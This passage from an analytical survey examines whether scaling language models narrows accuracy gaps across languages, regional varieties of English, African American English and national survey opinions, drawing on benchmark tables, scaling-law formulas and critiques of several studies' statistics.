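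All accuracies in the next table are for questions in the original language, averaged over languages. Random guessing would score 25%, so the last column is based on an estimate of the share of answers each model knew. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 38.4% means it knew about 18% of the answers.

| Model | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds, corrected for guessing |
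|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 65.4% | 45.3% | 20.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 50.5% | 36.1% | 14.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.5% | 46.9% | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 61.6% | 38.8% | 22.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 62.7% | 43.1% | 19.6 | 1.2 |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 42.8% | 35.2% | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Aya Expanse-32B | 57.2% | 38.7% | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 43.6% | 32.5% | 11.1 | 1.1 |
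| Apertus-70B | 45.1% | 32.2% | 12.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 | 0.8 |

In percentage points, the gap grows with size in four of the five families and more than doubles for Llama and Aya. For Llama, this looks like a floor effect, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 4.5 points above chance on region-embedded questions and could hardly have scored much lower. After the correction for guessing, Llama's gap in log-odds barely changes with size. This estimate is fragile near chance level. If the smaller model had scored one point higher or lower on region-embedded questions, its log-odds gap would be about 1.0 or 1.5 instead of 1.2.

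The English translations are a useful check because the small Llama model was further from chance on them. Its gap was 22.2 points, and the larger model's was 27.4. In log-odds, again corrected for guessing, both gaps were about 1.55. The larger model had learned many more facts of both types, but its accuracy on the less documented ones had not caught up.

The English scores also help separate knowledge from reading ability. Between the two Llama models, accuracy on region-embedded questions rose by 15.8 points in the original languages and by 10.2 points in English, so about two thirds of the improvement would have appeared without any better command of the original languages.

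Aya is the clearest case of a widening gap, because the difference in log-odds rises too. The comparison is also fairly well controlled, since the Aya models of both sizes had the same pretraining data, according to the first *INCLUDE* paper. Qwen 3 is the only family in which the gap narrows. Its accuracy rose by 4.3 points on region-embedded facts but by only 1.1 on region-anchored facts, where it fell between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The larger Apertus model is almost nine times the size of the smaller one but did no better on region-embedded facts.

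Gemini 3.5 Flash has a much smaller gap than the large open-weight models. A ceiling effect does not fully explain this, because its difference in log-odds is also smaller. The other three commercial models have gaps of 13.6 to 16.9 points. High accuracy on local facts is therefore possible, but these results do not show that size produced it, because the commercial models' sizes are unknown and their training data and methods differ from those of the open-weight models.

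Comparing two generations of Gemma suggests how much these other factors can matter. Gemma 4-31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3-27B, but it scored 57.0% on region-embedded questions, 10.1 points higher. Within Gemma 3, a more than sixfold increase in size brought a gain of 10.8 points. Part of Gemma 4's improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which Romanou and colleagues switched on for this model. Gemma 4's gap between the two kinds of fact was still 23.0 points, slightly wider than Gemma 3-27B's.

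### Facts missed in both languages

Romanou and colleagues also searched for facts that models seem to lack altogether. They called a region-anchored or region-embedded question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either language. This was true of 13.6% of these questions, but the share varied greatly between countries. Among countries with more than 2,000 such questions, the highest shares were:

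| Country | Questions | Knowledge-dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had shares above 30%, but each share is based on fewer than 260 questions. The results pool models of all sizes, so they don't show how many of these gaps the largest models have closed. A few strong models could answer a question correctly while the group as a whole scores at chance level.

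The ranking of countries is also uncertain. Each country's questions come from different exams, which vary in subject and difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to compare countries. Ghana's share is more than twice Kenya's, perhaps partly because Ghana's exams are harder.

Translation is especially a problem for the countries at the top of the list. The questions from Nigeria are in 13 languages, including Tangale and Jju, which have very little text online. GPT-5.5 probably translates worst from the languages it reads worst. If it garbles a question, models will answer it wrongly in English as well as in the original language, so a language problem will look like missing knowledge.

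Models scored significantly below chance on almost half of the knowledge-dark questions in Ghana and seven eighths of those in Qatar, which means that they tended to choose the same wrong answers. The cause may be a shared misconception, but a mistranslation or an error in the answer key would have the same effect.

The scores for individual languages raise the same doubt. On 993 questions in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, the small Gemma 3-4B scored highest, at 27.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 23.3%. If the questions are sound, even the strongest models lack nearly all the knowledge these exams test, and ranking them by size would be meaningless. But Gemini also scored only 31.7% in Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese and has far more text online than Oromo. That score seems more likely to reflect faulty questions than a lack of knowledge. Languages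 with fewer resources do not always have low scores, since Gemini scored 90.5% in Nepali and 92.2% in Gujarati.

### Countries that share a language

Scores by language can hide differences between countries, and *INCLUDE-2.0* covers 20 countries where the exams are in Spanish. Romanou and colleagues compared how much models gained from answering regional questions in Spanish instead of English. The gain averaged 0.2 points across the countries. It was 2.3 points for Costa Rica, but models did 4.4 points worse in Spanish on the questions from Panama, of which there were only 40.

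When asked in Chinese, models gained 3.6 points on questions from mainland China but lost 1.2 on questions from Hong Kong. The effect of using Portuguese did not differ clearly between Brazil and Portugal. These figures measure the benefit of using the local language, not how much models know about each country. They suggest that improving models' Chinese or Spanish will not help all speakers equally.

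### Buying football tickets in six languages

*Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025), a test of practical tasks, found that model size can have opposite effects in different model families. Models buy football tickets in a simulated online shop. The test has English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish versions, each with clubs and cities from a national league. A user might ask for the cheapest match of their favourite team in a certain city. In 15% of cases no match fits the request, and the model should buy nothing.

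Each model tries 170 requests per language, three times each. To favour reliability, the score for each request is the cube of the success rate, so two successes in three attempts earn only (2/3)³, or about 0.3 of a point. Almeida and colleagues measured variation across languages by the standard deviation. It fell as models got larger for GPT-OSS and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. It rose for Qwen2.5, the ordinary ("dense") Qwen3 models and xLAM-2.

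The max-min gaps calculated from their scores show the same split:

| Family, smallest and largest model | Average score | Max-min gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion parameters | 25%, then 72% | 17, then 9 | 1.0, then 0.4 |
| Qwen3 mixture-of-experts, 30 and 235 billion | 33%, then 88% | 14, then 6 | 0.7, then 0.6 |
| Qwen3 dense, 4 and 32 billion | 23%, then 52% | 7, then 16 | 0.4, then 0.6 |
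| Qwen2.5, 3 and 72 billion | 11%, then 38% | 4, then 23 | 0.4, then 1.0 |
| xLAM-2, 3 and 32 billion | 6%, then 26% | 8, then 10 | 1.4, then 0.5 |

Average scores explain part of this. The gap narrowed in the two families whose largest models scored well above 50%, and widened in those whose largest models stayed near 50% or below. For the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, the narrowing is mostly a ceiling effect, since the gap hardly changed when measured in log-odds.

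For GPT-OSS, by contrast, the gap halved in points and fell by more than half in log-odds, even though its two models scored about equally far from 50%, one below and one above. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points with this many requests, so the larger model may perform equally well in all six languages. For Qwen2.5, the gap widened in both points and log-odds, and 23 points is far more than chance would produce. Almeida and colleagues think the mix of languages in each family's training data probably explains such differences.

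*Ticket-Bench* provides little evidence about under-served regions, because all six languages have plenty of text online and the shop provides the local facts a model needs. The lowest scores were not in the languages with the least text. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored lowest in English (25%) and highest in Portuguese (48%).

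## Regional varieties of English in controlled training runs

Developers rarely publish everything that went into a released model family, so outsiders can only guess why the gap narrows with size in one family and widens in another. Researchers who train their own models can control the design, the data and the compute. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models this way and measured how well they predicted English texts from 11 countries and territories.

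### One design, three collections of text

All 255 models share the same basic design, Alibaba's Qwen 3 architecture, and fixed formulas set training details such as how fast the weights change. Held and colleagues trained 85 models on each of three public text collections. CommonPile contains only permissively licensed text, including much academic work and many public legal documents. DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC combines web pages with synthetic rephrasings. A pattern that appears with all three collections is unlikely to result from the peculiarities of any one of them.

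Held and colleagues trained models at seven compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so within a budget a larger model trains on less text. If the model is too large, it gets too little text to train on, but if it is too small, it lacks the capacity to learn from the text it gets. The researchers therefore trained several sizes within each budget to find the best one, then tracked how error at the best size fell as the budget grew. Scale here means compute, with model size and data growing together.

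The compute budgets are small. The largest is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took thousands of times as much compute.

### From two error curves to one ratio

Suppose that a model's error on text from one group falls as a power law in compute, F:

error(F) = k / F^β

Here k sets the level of the error and β is the rate of improvement. Let A be a reference group, in this case American English, and let B be another variety. Each has its own k and β. Dividing B's error by A's gives

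G(F) = (k_B / F^β_B) / (k_A / F^β_A) = (k_B / k_A) × F^(β_A − β_B)

The ratio is therefore a power law too. Held and colleagues write it as

G(F) = γ F^Δβ, with γ = k_B / k_A and Δβ = β_A − β_B

If F is counted in multiples of the smallest budget, γ is the starting gap and Δβ determines how the gap changes as F grows. When B starts with the higher error, a positive Δβ means B improves more slowly and falls further behind, while a negative Δβ means it is catching up. Taking logarithms gives ln G = ln γ + Δβ ln F, a straight line whose slope researchers can estimate directly from the trained models. Held and colleagues interpret a slope only if its sign is statistically significant.

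In this invented example, groups B and C both start with 5% more error than group A. The rates of improvement are 0.080 for A, 0.077 for B and 0.082 for C, so Δβ is 0.003 for B and −0.002 for C.

| Compute | Error, A | Error, B | Error, C | Ratio, B to A | Ratio, C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.200 | 1.260 | 1.260 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 10^19 | 0.998 | 1.055 | 1.043 | 1.057 | 1.045 |
| 10^20 | 0.830 | 0.884 | 0.864 | 1.065 | 1.040 |

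With a hundred times more compute, group B's excess error rises to 6.5% and group C's falls to 4.0%. At this rate, group C would reach parity only with about 40 billion times the smallest compute budget.

The result here also depends on the measure. B falls behind A when their errors are compared as a ratio, but the difference between them shrinks from 0.060 to 0.054. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because, in large models, small differences in prediction error can go with large differences in usefulness.

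Separating γ from Δβ also helps because some texts are less predictable than others, regardless of who wrote them. Like differences in difficulty between cultural questions, this affects the starting gap more than how the gap changes with scale.

### Canada catches up, Nigeria falls behind

The test texts come from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for each variety, from speakers with at least a high-school education. Held and colleagues used only the written part because the American spoken part was unavailable. They measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte (roughly one letter) of a text using the model's predictions. A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

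Error fell for every variety as compute grew, but the gap with American English widened for some varieties and narrowed for others. The table shows how each variety's excess error, as a percentage of the American error, changed with each tenfold increase in compute. The ranges cover the three text collections.

| Variety | Change in the gap per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 points |
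| Singapore | narrowed by 0 to 0.1 |
| Nigeria | widened by 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Sri Lanka | widened by 0.5 to 0.9 |

The directions of change are the same whichever text the models were trained on, which makes them fairly convincing. The changes are small. If Nigerian English started with 5% more error than American English and the gap kept widening at the fastest observed rate, a further millionfold increase in compute would raise that to about 10%.

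The ranking of varieties can also change with scale. With DCLM Baseline, the curves for Canada and Sri Lanka cross at 3 × 10^19 operations, so the variety with the highest error in a small model may not have the highest error in a larger one. The account of Singapore and Nigeria is less reliable. With CommonPile, Singapore reportedly started behind Nigeria and overtook it at 6 × 10^19 operations, yet led by about 3 points at 10^20. The slopes in the table are too small to produce that lead so quickly.

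Varieties with more speakers online gained more from scale. Held and colleagues compared each variety's slope with the estimated number of English-speaking internet users in that place when the corpus was collected. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all three text collections. A tenfold larger online population was associated with a slope 0.3 to 0.4 points more favourable per tenfold increase in compute. The starting gaps were not clearly related to population.

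A plausible reason is that places with more people online contributed more of the training text. But the number of internet users decades ago is a rough measure of how much text each place contributed, and the correlation is based on only ten varieties besides American English. People in countries with many English speakers online may also write in ways closer to American usage.

### Why academic subjects look different

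The same models had a much more encouraging result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Held and colleagues used science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the reference group. The table gives the excess error of the other subjects at 10^18 and 10^20 operations.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Health, business and other |
|---|---|---|---|
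| CommonPile | 29%, then 5% or less | 16%, then 5% or less | 19%, then 5% or less |
| DCLM Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then about 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then about 0% | 8%, then about 0% |

The ratio of humanities error to science error fell by roughly 4% to 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, while none of the four regional ratios above changed by as much as 1%. Held and colleagues conclude that gaps between academic subjects close without special effort if there is enough compute.

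The two tests are not quite comparable, though. On MMLU, the models saw four possible answers and were scored on how well they predicted the full text of the correct one. A model could reduce its error considerably just by learning to repeat one of these options, which running text from Nigeria or Canada does not include. Part of the convergence may therefore come from learning the format. Models this small typically answer only slightly more MMLU questions correctly than they would by guessing at random.

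### Size, data and the limits of prediction error

Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. With training text fixed at 10 billion tokens, increasing model size produced much the same regional shifts as increasing compute had. (A figure caption gives the amount as about 500 million tokens, but that would put many of the runs below the smallest compute budget.) When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more and more text, performance improved on all the varieties together and the relative gaps hardly changed. The researchers conclude that model size, not the amount of data, drives the shifts.

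In these runs, increasing model size narrowed the gap for Canadian English but widened it for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. The finding about data is weaker than the finding about size because it comes from a single model with only 40 million parameters. At 10 billion tokens, that model had already seen 250 tokens per parameter and may have had little room left for rarer usage. In Wang and colleagues' image models, more data improved Telugu results much more when the model was larger.

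The formula also has no term for error that scale cannot remove. If this unavoidable error is 0.60 for American texts and 0.65 for Nigerian ones, and the removable part falls from 0.6 to 0.2 for both, the ratio of Nigerian to American error rises from 1.04 to 1.06, even though the model has learned the same amount about both. Such differences could produce slopes as small as those in the study. But they would not easily explain the correlation with population unless people in places with fewer internet users happened to write less predictably.

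Prediction error also reflects both command of the language and local knowledge, which *INCLUDE-2.0* tries to separate. In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether models could recognise varieties of English from the language alone, so they first had to remove texts from the same corpus that contained clues such as "Sydney" or "naira", the Nigerian currency.

Lower prediction error does not guarantee more useful answers, and Held and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two is poorly understood for language variation. They released all their models, and researchers have since used the same kind of training runs to study answers to opinion surveys.

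### Learning from one's own group and from everyone

An earlier theory explains how a group's share of the data could affect its rate of improvement. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's error as

error_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the number from all groups. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone's. The last term, δ_g, is error that no amount of data removes.

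For instance, suppose income rises with education in the same way for two groups, but from different starting levels. Data from both groups can be used to estimate the common pattern, but only a group's own data can be used to estimate its starting level.

In an invented case, 90% of the examples come from group A and 10% from group B. The two groups are otherwise identical, with σ² = 0.5, p = 0.1, τ² = 20, q = 0.4 and δ = 0.

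| Examples from both groups | Error, A | Error, B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.704 | 0.753 | 0.049 | 1.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.031 | 1.15 |

At first, most of the error is shared, so the groups are nearly equal. The shared error then falls quickly, leaving the error that depends on each group's own examples. B has few examples, so it falls behind in relative terms even though its share of the data never changes. Nigerian and Sri Lankan English followed a similar pattern.

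The ratio in this example eventually levels off at about 1.25, so a straight line fitted to the early results would predict too much widening. If p were larger than q, the shared error would be the last to disappear and the ratio would approach 1. That might describe academic subjects, if a model is limited mostly by its general reading ability.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. For book reviews, online courses and incomes, p was smaller than q in every group, as in the invented case. For photographs of animals and vehicles, examples from the other group made almost no difference. However, the groups were not regions, and the models were not language models. Rolf and colleagues also warn against taking the fitted values literally, because quite different values can fit the same data.

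They had this problem when they used small samples of book reviews from two genres to plan a larger collection. On average, the plan gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal shares or population shares did. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre in the largest collection ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The theory also implies that a minority group's share of the data should often exceed its share of the population, even if the only goal is to minimise average error, because each additional example reduces error more for a group that has few. If the groups differ only in size and p is 0.5, the best share of the data for a group that makes up 10% of the population is about 19%.

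### African American English in released models

Tests of released models cannot control the training data, but they measure correct answers and include much larger models. The most careful ones use the same questions in two dialects. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and further reviewers checked that each version asked for the same thing as the original.

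These are the scores when the models received the problems without further instructions. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 62.8% | 56.2% | 6.6 | 0.27 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | 45.6% | 41.0% | 4.6 | 0.19 |
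| Phi-3, 7 billion | 53.0% | 42.1% | 10.9 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 51.3% | 45.4% | 5.9 | 0.24 |

The gap between dialects was statistically significant for every model Lin and colleagues tested except the smaller Llama. They conclude that size alone does not solve the problem. In Llama 3 the gap clearly grew with size. Part of that growth is a floor effect, because the smaller model solved almost none of the planning problems in either dialect. Excluding those problems, the gap still rises from about 2 points to 6, or from 0.09 to 0.29 in log-odds. In Phi-3 the gap shows no steady trend with size. When asked to reason step by step, the largest Phi-3 model had a slightly smaller gap than the smallest, 5.5 points against 6.7.

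OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a gap of only 2.6 points, largely because its scores were high. In log-odds, its gap was 0.25, about the same as for the larger Llama 3.

The gap persists in newer models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test with corrected questions and found a gap in every model family and size, including GPT-5.5 and its smaller version. Yang also measured prediction error in nine models from three families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Error per token was higher for African American English in all nine, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats (a unit like the bit), and the difference did not depend on model size. If total error falls as models grow, a constant difference means that the ratio between the two varieties' errors rises, as with Nigerian English.

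Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to explain the lost accuracy. On average, Yang's models lost 3.1 points on African American English but at most 1.2 when Yang scrambled the letters or translated the questions into another language. Splitting the text into single letters instead of the usual word pieces also did not reliably shrink the gap.

Dialect affects models' judgments as well as their problem-solving. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports how six models labelled the sentiment of social media posts. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of the posts received different labels in African American English and Standard English. The share was more than a third for Llama-3.1-70B, so a large model can still be highly sensitive to dialect.

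In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammatical rules to convert test questions into six varieties of English. Their comparison of three models shows how easily such results mislead. Converting MMLU questions into African American English did not change Gemma-2B's score, but it lowered Mistral 7B's by 1.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 2.3. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English, Gemma lost the most, at 15.6 points, while the other two each lost 7.7.

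Gemma scored 34.1% on this four-option test, so almost two thirds of its correct answers were probably guesses. These guesses hide its gap in the first comparison and exaggerate it in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the loss fell from 3.6 points for Gemma to 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini, but the difference in log-odds was about 0.17 for both.

Singaporean English had some of the largest losses in Pan and colleagues' tests, but its gap did not widen in Held and colleagues' runs. Pan and colleagues used colloquial grammar, while the corpus in Held and colleagues' runs contains writing by educated Singaporeans. The controlled runs may therefore understate the difficulties of people who write to a chatbot the way they speak.

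### Recognising a variety

Oh and colleagues tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English in a conversation and choose a reply in the same variety. Accuracy rose with model size (estimated for Anthropic's models), then levelled off, with the best models at around 70%. Large models still tended to mistake other varieties for American or British English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly 33% of the time and called it American almost as often. Canadian English was also the variety whose gap narrowed in the controlled runs. Its similarity to American English would make it easy to predict but also hard to distinguish from American English.

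Training on suitable examples helped more than increasing model size. Qwen3-8B scored about 30% on single exchanges before Oh and colleagues trained it on their conversations, and about 90% afterwards, outperforming the largest models. Those test questions had the same format as the training examples, so some of the gain may not carry over to other settings. On real texts from the International Corpus of English, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3%.

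## Survey answers and norm ratings from different societies

The controlled runs on regional English measured how well models predict text. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) later used one third of those models to study opinions, which have no single right answer. They tested whether models could predict how a population's answers divide, and whether more training compute improved the predictions.

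### Predicting how a group divides

The human answers come from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. Ziems and colleagues grouped respondents by place, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity and urban or rural residence. One of their prompts describes a working-class woman in rural Bangladesh, born between 1981 and 1996, who has a primary education and considers religion very important. The model has to predict how people like her rate the importance of family by giving a probability to each of four options. The researchers kept only questions that at least 30 members of a group had answered. This left 17 countries and territories, nearly all in Asia and Africa, with Canada the only rich Western country.

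They measured error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the share of people who chose option x and Q(x) is the model's prediction, then

KL divergence = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all the options. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose that 70% of people agree with a statement and 30% disagree:

| Prediction | Agree | Disagree | KL divergence |
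|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Overconfident model | 95% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Reversed model | 30% | 70% | 0.34 |

The overconfident model picks the right majority, so it would score as well on accuracy as the cautious one. But it gives almost no weight to the answers of people who disagree, so its KL divergence is almost as high as that of the model that gets the majority wrong. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also uses KL divergence to find cases where a model gives too little weight to answers that many people give.

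KL divergence is hard to compare between countries. A model that always predicts an even split has a KL divergence of 0.02 where people divide 60–40, but 0.37 where they divide 90–10. Errors can therefore start out larger for countries whose people mostly agree, even if the model has learned equally little about every country.

### Two experiments with different results for Myanmar

In the first experiment, Ziems and colleagues tested the 85 models that Held and colleagues had trained on DCLM Baseline. Error fell steadily as compute grew. A straight line on logarithmic axes explained 85% of the variation in error for the whole survey and 90% for Myanmar.

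Part of this progress may require little knowledge of particular countries. Small models first have to learn the multiple-choice format, as they do on MMLU. They can also reduce their error everywhere by learning what most people in the world answer, for instance that family is very important. One could test for country-specific knowledge by checking whether a model's prediction for Myanmar matches the answers from Myanmar better than its prediction for Thailand does.

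The second experiment used 35 released models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined each model's scores on more than a dozen general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, into a single measure of general ability. This measure explained 60% of the variation in survey error between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

Ziems and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. They counted mentions of ten large cities per country in a sample of one billion tokens from DCLM Baseline. Canada's cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistan's 3,627 times and Myanmar's 761 times. The more often a country's cities appeared, the more closely a model's error on that country's survey answers followed the model's general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

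The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The published counts cover only eight of the 17 places. They come from the training text of the 85 controlled models, but the correlation concerns the released models, which were trained on other data. City names are also a rough measure. The researchers left out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, a city in both India and Pakistan, but kept Ariana, a Tunisian city whose name is also a woman's name, and Tripoli, a city in both Libya and Lebanon. Including these names may be why Tunisia and Libya have higher counts than South Korea.

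### A loose fit is not slow progress

The percentages for Canada, Pakistan and Myanmar measure how tightly the models cluster around a trend line. They don't measure how steep the line is, and whether a country catches up depends on the steepness. In an invented example, error falls by 0.05 in both countries for each standard deviation of general ability, but other differences between models scatter the results more widely in one of them:

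| | Improvement per standard deviation of ability | Scatter from other causes | Variation explained by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 61% |
| Country B | 0.05 | 0.17 | 8% |

Both countries benefit equally from better models, although their percentages are close to those of Canada and Myanmar.

Ziems and colleagues plot a line for each place in the controlled runs but quote only Myanmar's slope in the text, −0.25. On logarithmic axes, that slope would mean that ten times the compute removes about 44% of the error. In relative terms, Myanmar is catching up with Canada only if Canada's slope is shallower.

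For the released models, the paper's conclusion lists Pakistan and Myanmar among the tasks with the weakest slopes. This supports the claim that performance improves more slowly for under-represented populations, but the estimates are very uncertain. With 35 models, correlations this weak are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for Myanmar's slope would run from a slight worsening to more than twice the estimated improvement. Several models from the same family also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

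Compute therefore predicted the error for Myanmar well among models trained on the same text, but general ability predicted it poorly among models trained on different text. This may be because released models differ in how much text about Myanmar they were trained on, which English-language benchmarks do not measure. The 35 models include the multilingual models BLOOM and XGLM, which are weak by current standards but may contain more information about Pakistan or Myanmar than their benchmark scores suggest. For Canada, the strongest correlations were with English common-sense tests, which probably depend on everyday expectations that Canadians share with Americans.

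Neither experiment isolates model size. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) comes closer by testing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Except for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, larger models matched each country's survey answers more closely. But scores can rise for every country without the gaps between countries narrowing.

### Would 83 times the compute be enough?

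The lowest average error any released model achieved was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Even so, Ziems and colleagues estimate that Myanmar's error could approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They divide the remaining error by the slope (0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92) and raise ten to that power.

This calculation treats the slope as a fixed drop of 0.25 for every tenfold increase in compute. But their scaling law relates the logarithm of error to the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase should multiply the error by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56. The two readings soon diverge:

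| Compute, compared with the best released model | Error with a fixed drop | Error with the scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

A fixed drop would eventually make the error negative, which is impossible for KL divergence. Under the scaling law, 83 times the compute still leaves a third of the error, and reducing the error to 0.01 would take about five million times the compute.

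Even a perfect model would not reach a KL divergence of zero, because the survey figures are estimates from small groups. For a question with k options and n respondents, chance alone produces an average divergence of about (k − 1)/(2n). With four options and 30 people, that is 0.05. This average is higher in places with fewer respondents per group, so some of the difference between Myanmar and India could come from the survey's group sizes.

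The estimate also takes its slope from the small controlled models and its starting point from a much larger released one. The released models provide a test of whether that slope continues. Llama 3.1-8B, one of the 35, was trained with thousands of times as much compute as the largest controlled run, yet no released model had an average error below 0.48 for Myanmar. Either the slope flattens, or DCLM Baseline suits this task unusually well. Ziems and colleagues advise treating their extrapolations as rough estimates of magnitude. The figure of 83 is not usable evidence on whether compute can close the gap.

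The study also covers only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to behave as assistants. The researchers chose them because that further training tends to narrow the range of opinions a model gives. The results may therefore not hold for the chatbots most people use.

### Knowing a country's opinions and matching them

A model can predict what people in a country think without giving similar answers itself. In the survey task above, the prompt names the group and the model predicts that group's opinions. When someone in Denmark asks a chatbot for advice, the prompt usually doesn't mention Denmark, and the model's default answer may reflect opinions from elsewhere. A larger model could get better at the survey task while its default answers stayed the same. Matching local opinion is not always desirable, for example on whether women should have equal rights, but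 a model that can predict local opinion can at least take it into account.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* shows that models' survey answers depend on how a prompt mentions a country. It tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. Some prompts gave the user's country, some told the model to play a person from that country, and others asked it to predict how people there would answer. Naming the country often changed the answers considerably but did not always bring them closer to those of real people.

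To study models' default answers, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked nine models in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese to imagine ten random people's replies to a topic. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the people lived. Another model then labelled each reply as for or against. Support was the share of replies in favour, excluding unclear ones, so seven for, one against and two unclear gave 7/8, or 87.5%. The researchers ranked the topics by support and compared this ranking with survey data from countries where people speak the language.

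The researchers tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. The nine models come from three families: Google's Gemma (2 to 27 billion parameters), the research institute AI2's OLMo (7 to 32 billion) and OpenAI's "turbo" series. Positive numbers in the table mean that better language ability went with a closer match.

| | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
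|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

For Gemma, all four relationships were statistically significant. In OpenAI's series, the models that were better at English and Portuguese matched the values of those languages' speakers less closely. These models differ in later training as well as size, so the decline may be unrelated to size. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skills help a weak model follow the instructions, but that beyond some point the preferences of developers and the people who rate a model's answers matter more. If so, larger models would narrow the gap for a language that smaller ones handle badly, and then stop narrowing it.

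Each number in the table is based on only about three models, so the differences between families could partly depend on which models the study included. Models also answered less consistently than people. Correlations between repeated samples of survey respondents were 0.66 to 0.84, and most models fell below that. More consistent models scored higher, so the regression controlled for consistency. Without that correction, a larger model could seem to match a culture better only because its answers vary less.

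The best models reached a correlation of about 0.7 with local values, but a model that perfectly reproduced American values would do at least as well for most of the surveyed countries, because their values mostly correlate at 0.7 to 0.95 with each other. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore compared each model's match with American values and with local ones. All nine models were closer to American values than to local ones when they answered in Portuguese, but only one was in Danish and none were in Dutch. In English, all nine were closer to the United States than to other English-speaking countries on average. The bias toward American values did not change consistently with newer or larger models in any family.

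Models may do well in Danish and Dutch because most speakers of each language live in one country, so text in it mostly reflects that country's values, while Portuguese text comes from several countries with different values. The study provides little evidence about the regions that models serve worst, since three of its four languages come from northern or western Europe and all four have plenty of text online.

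### Everyday norms in 90 societies

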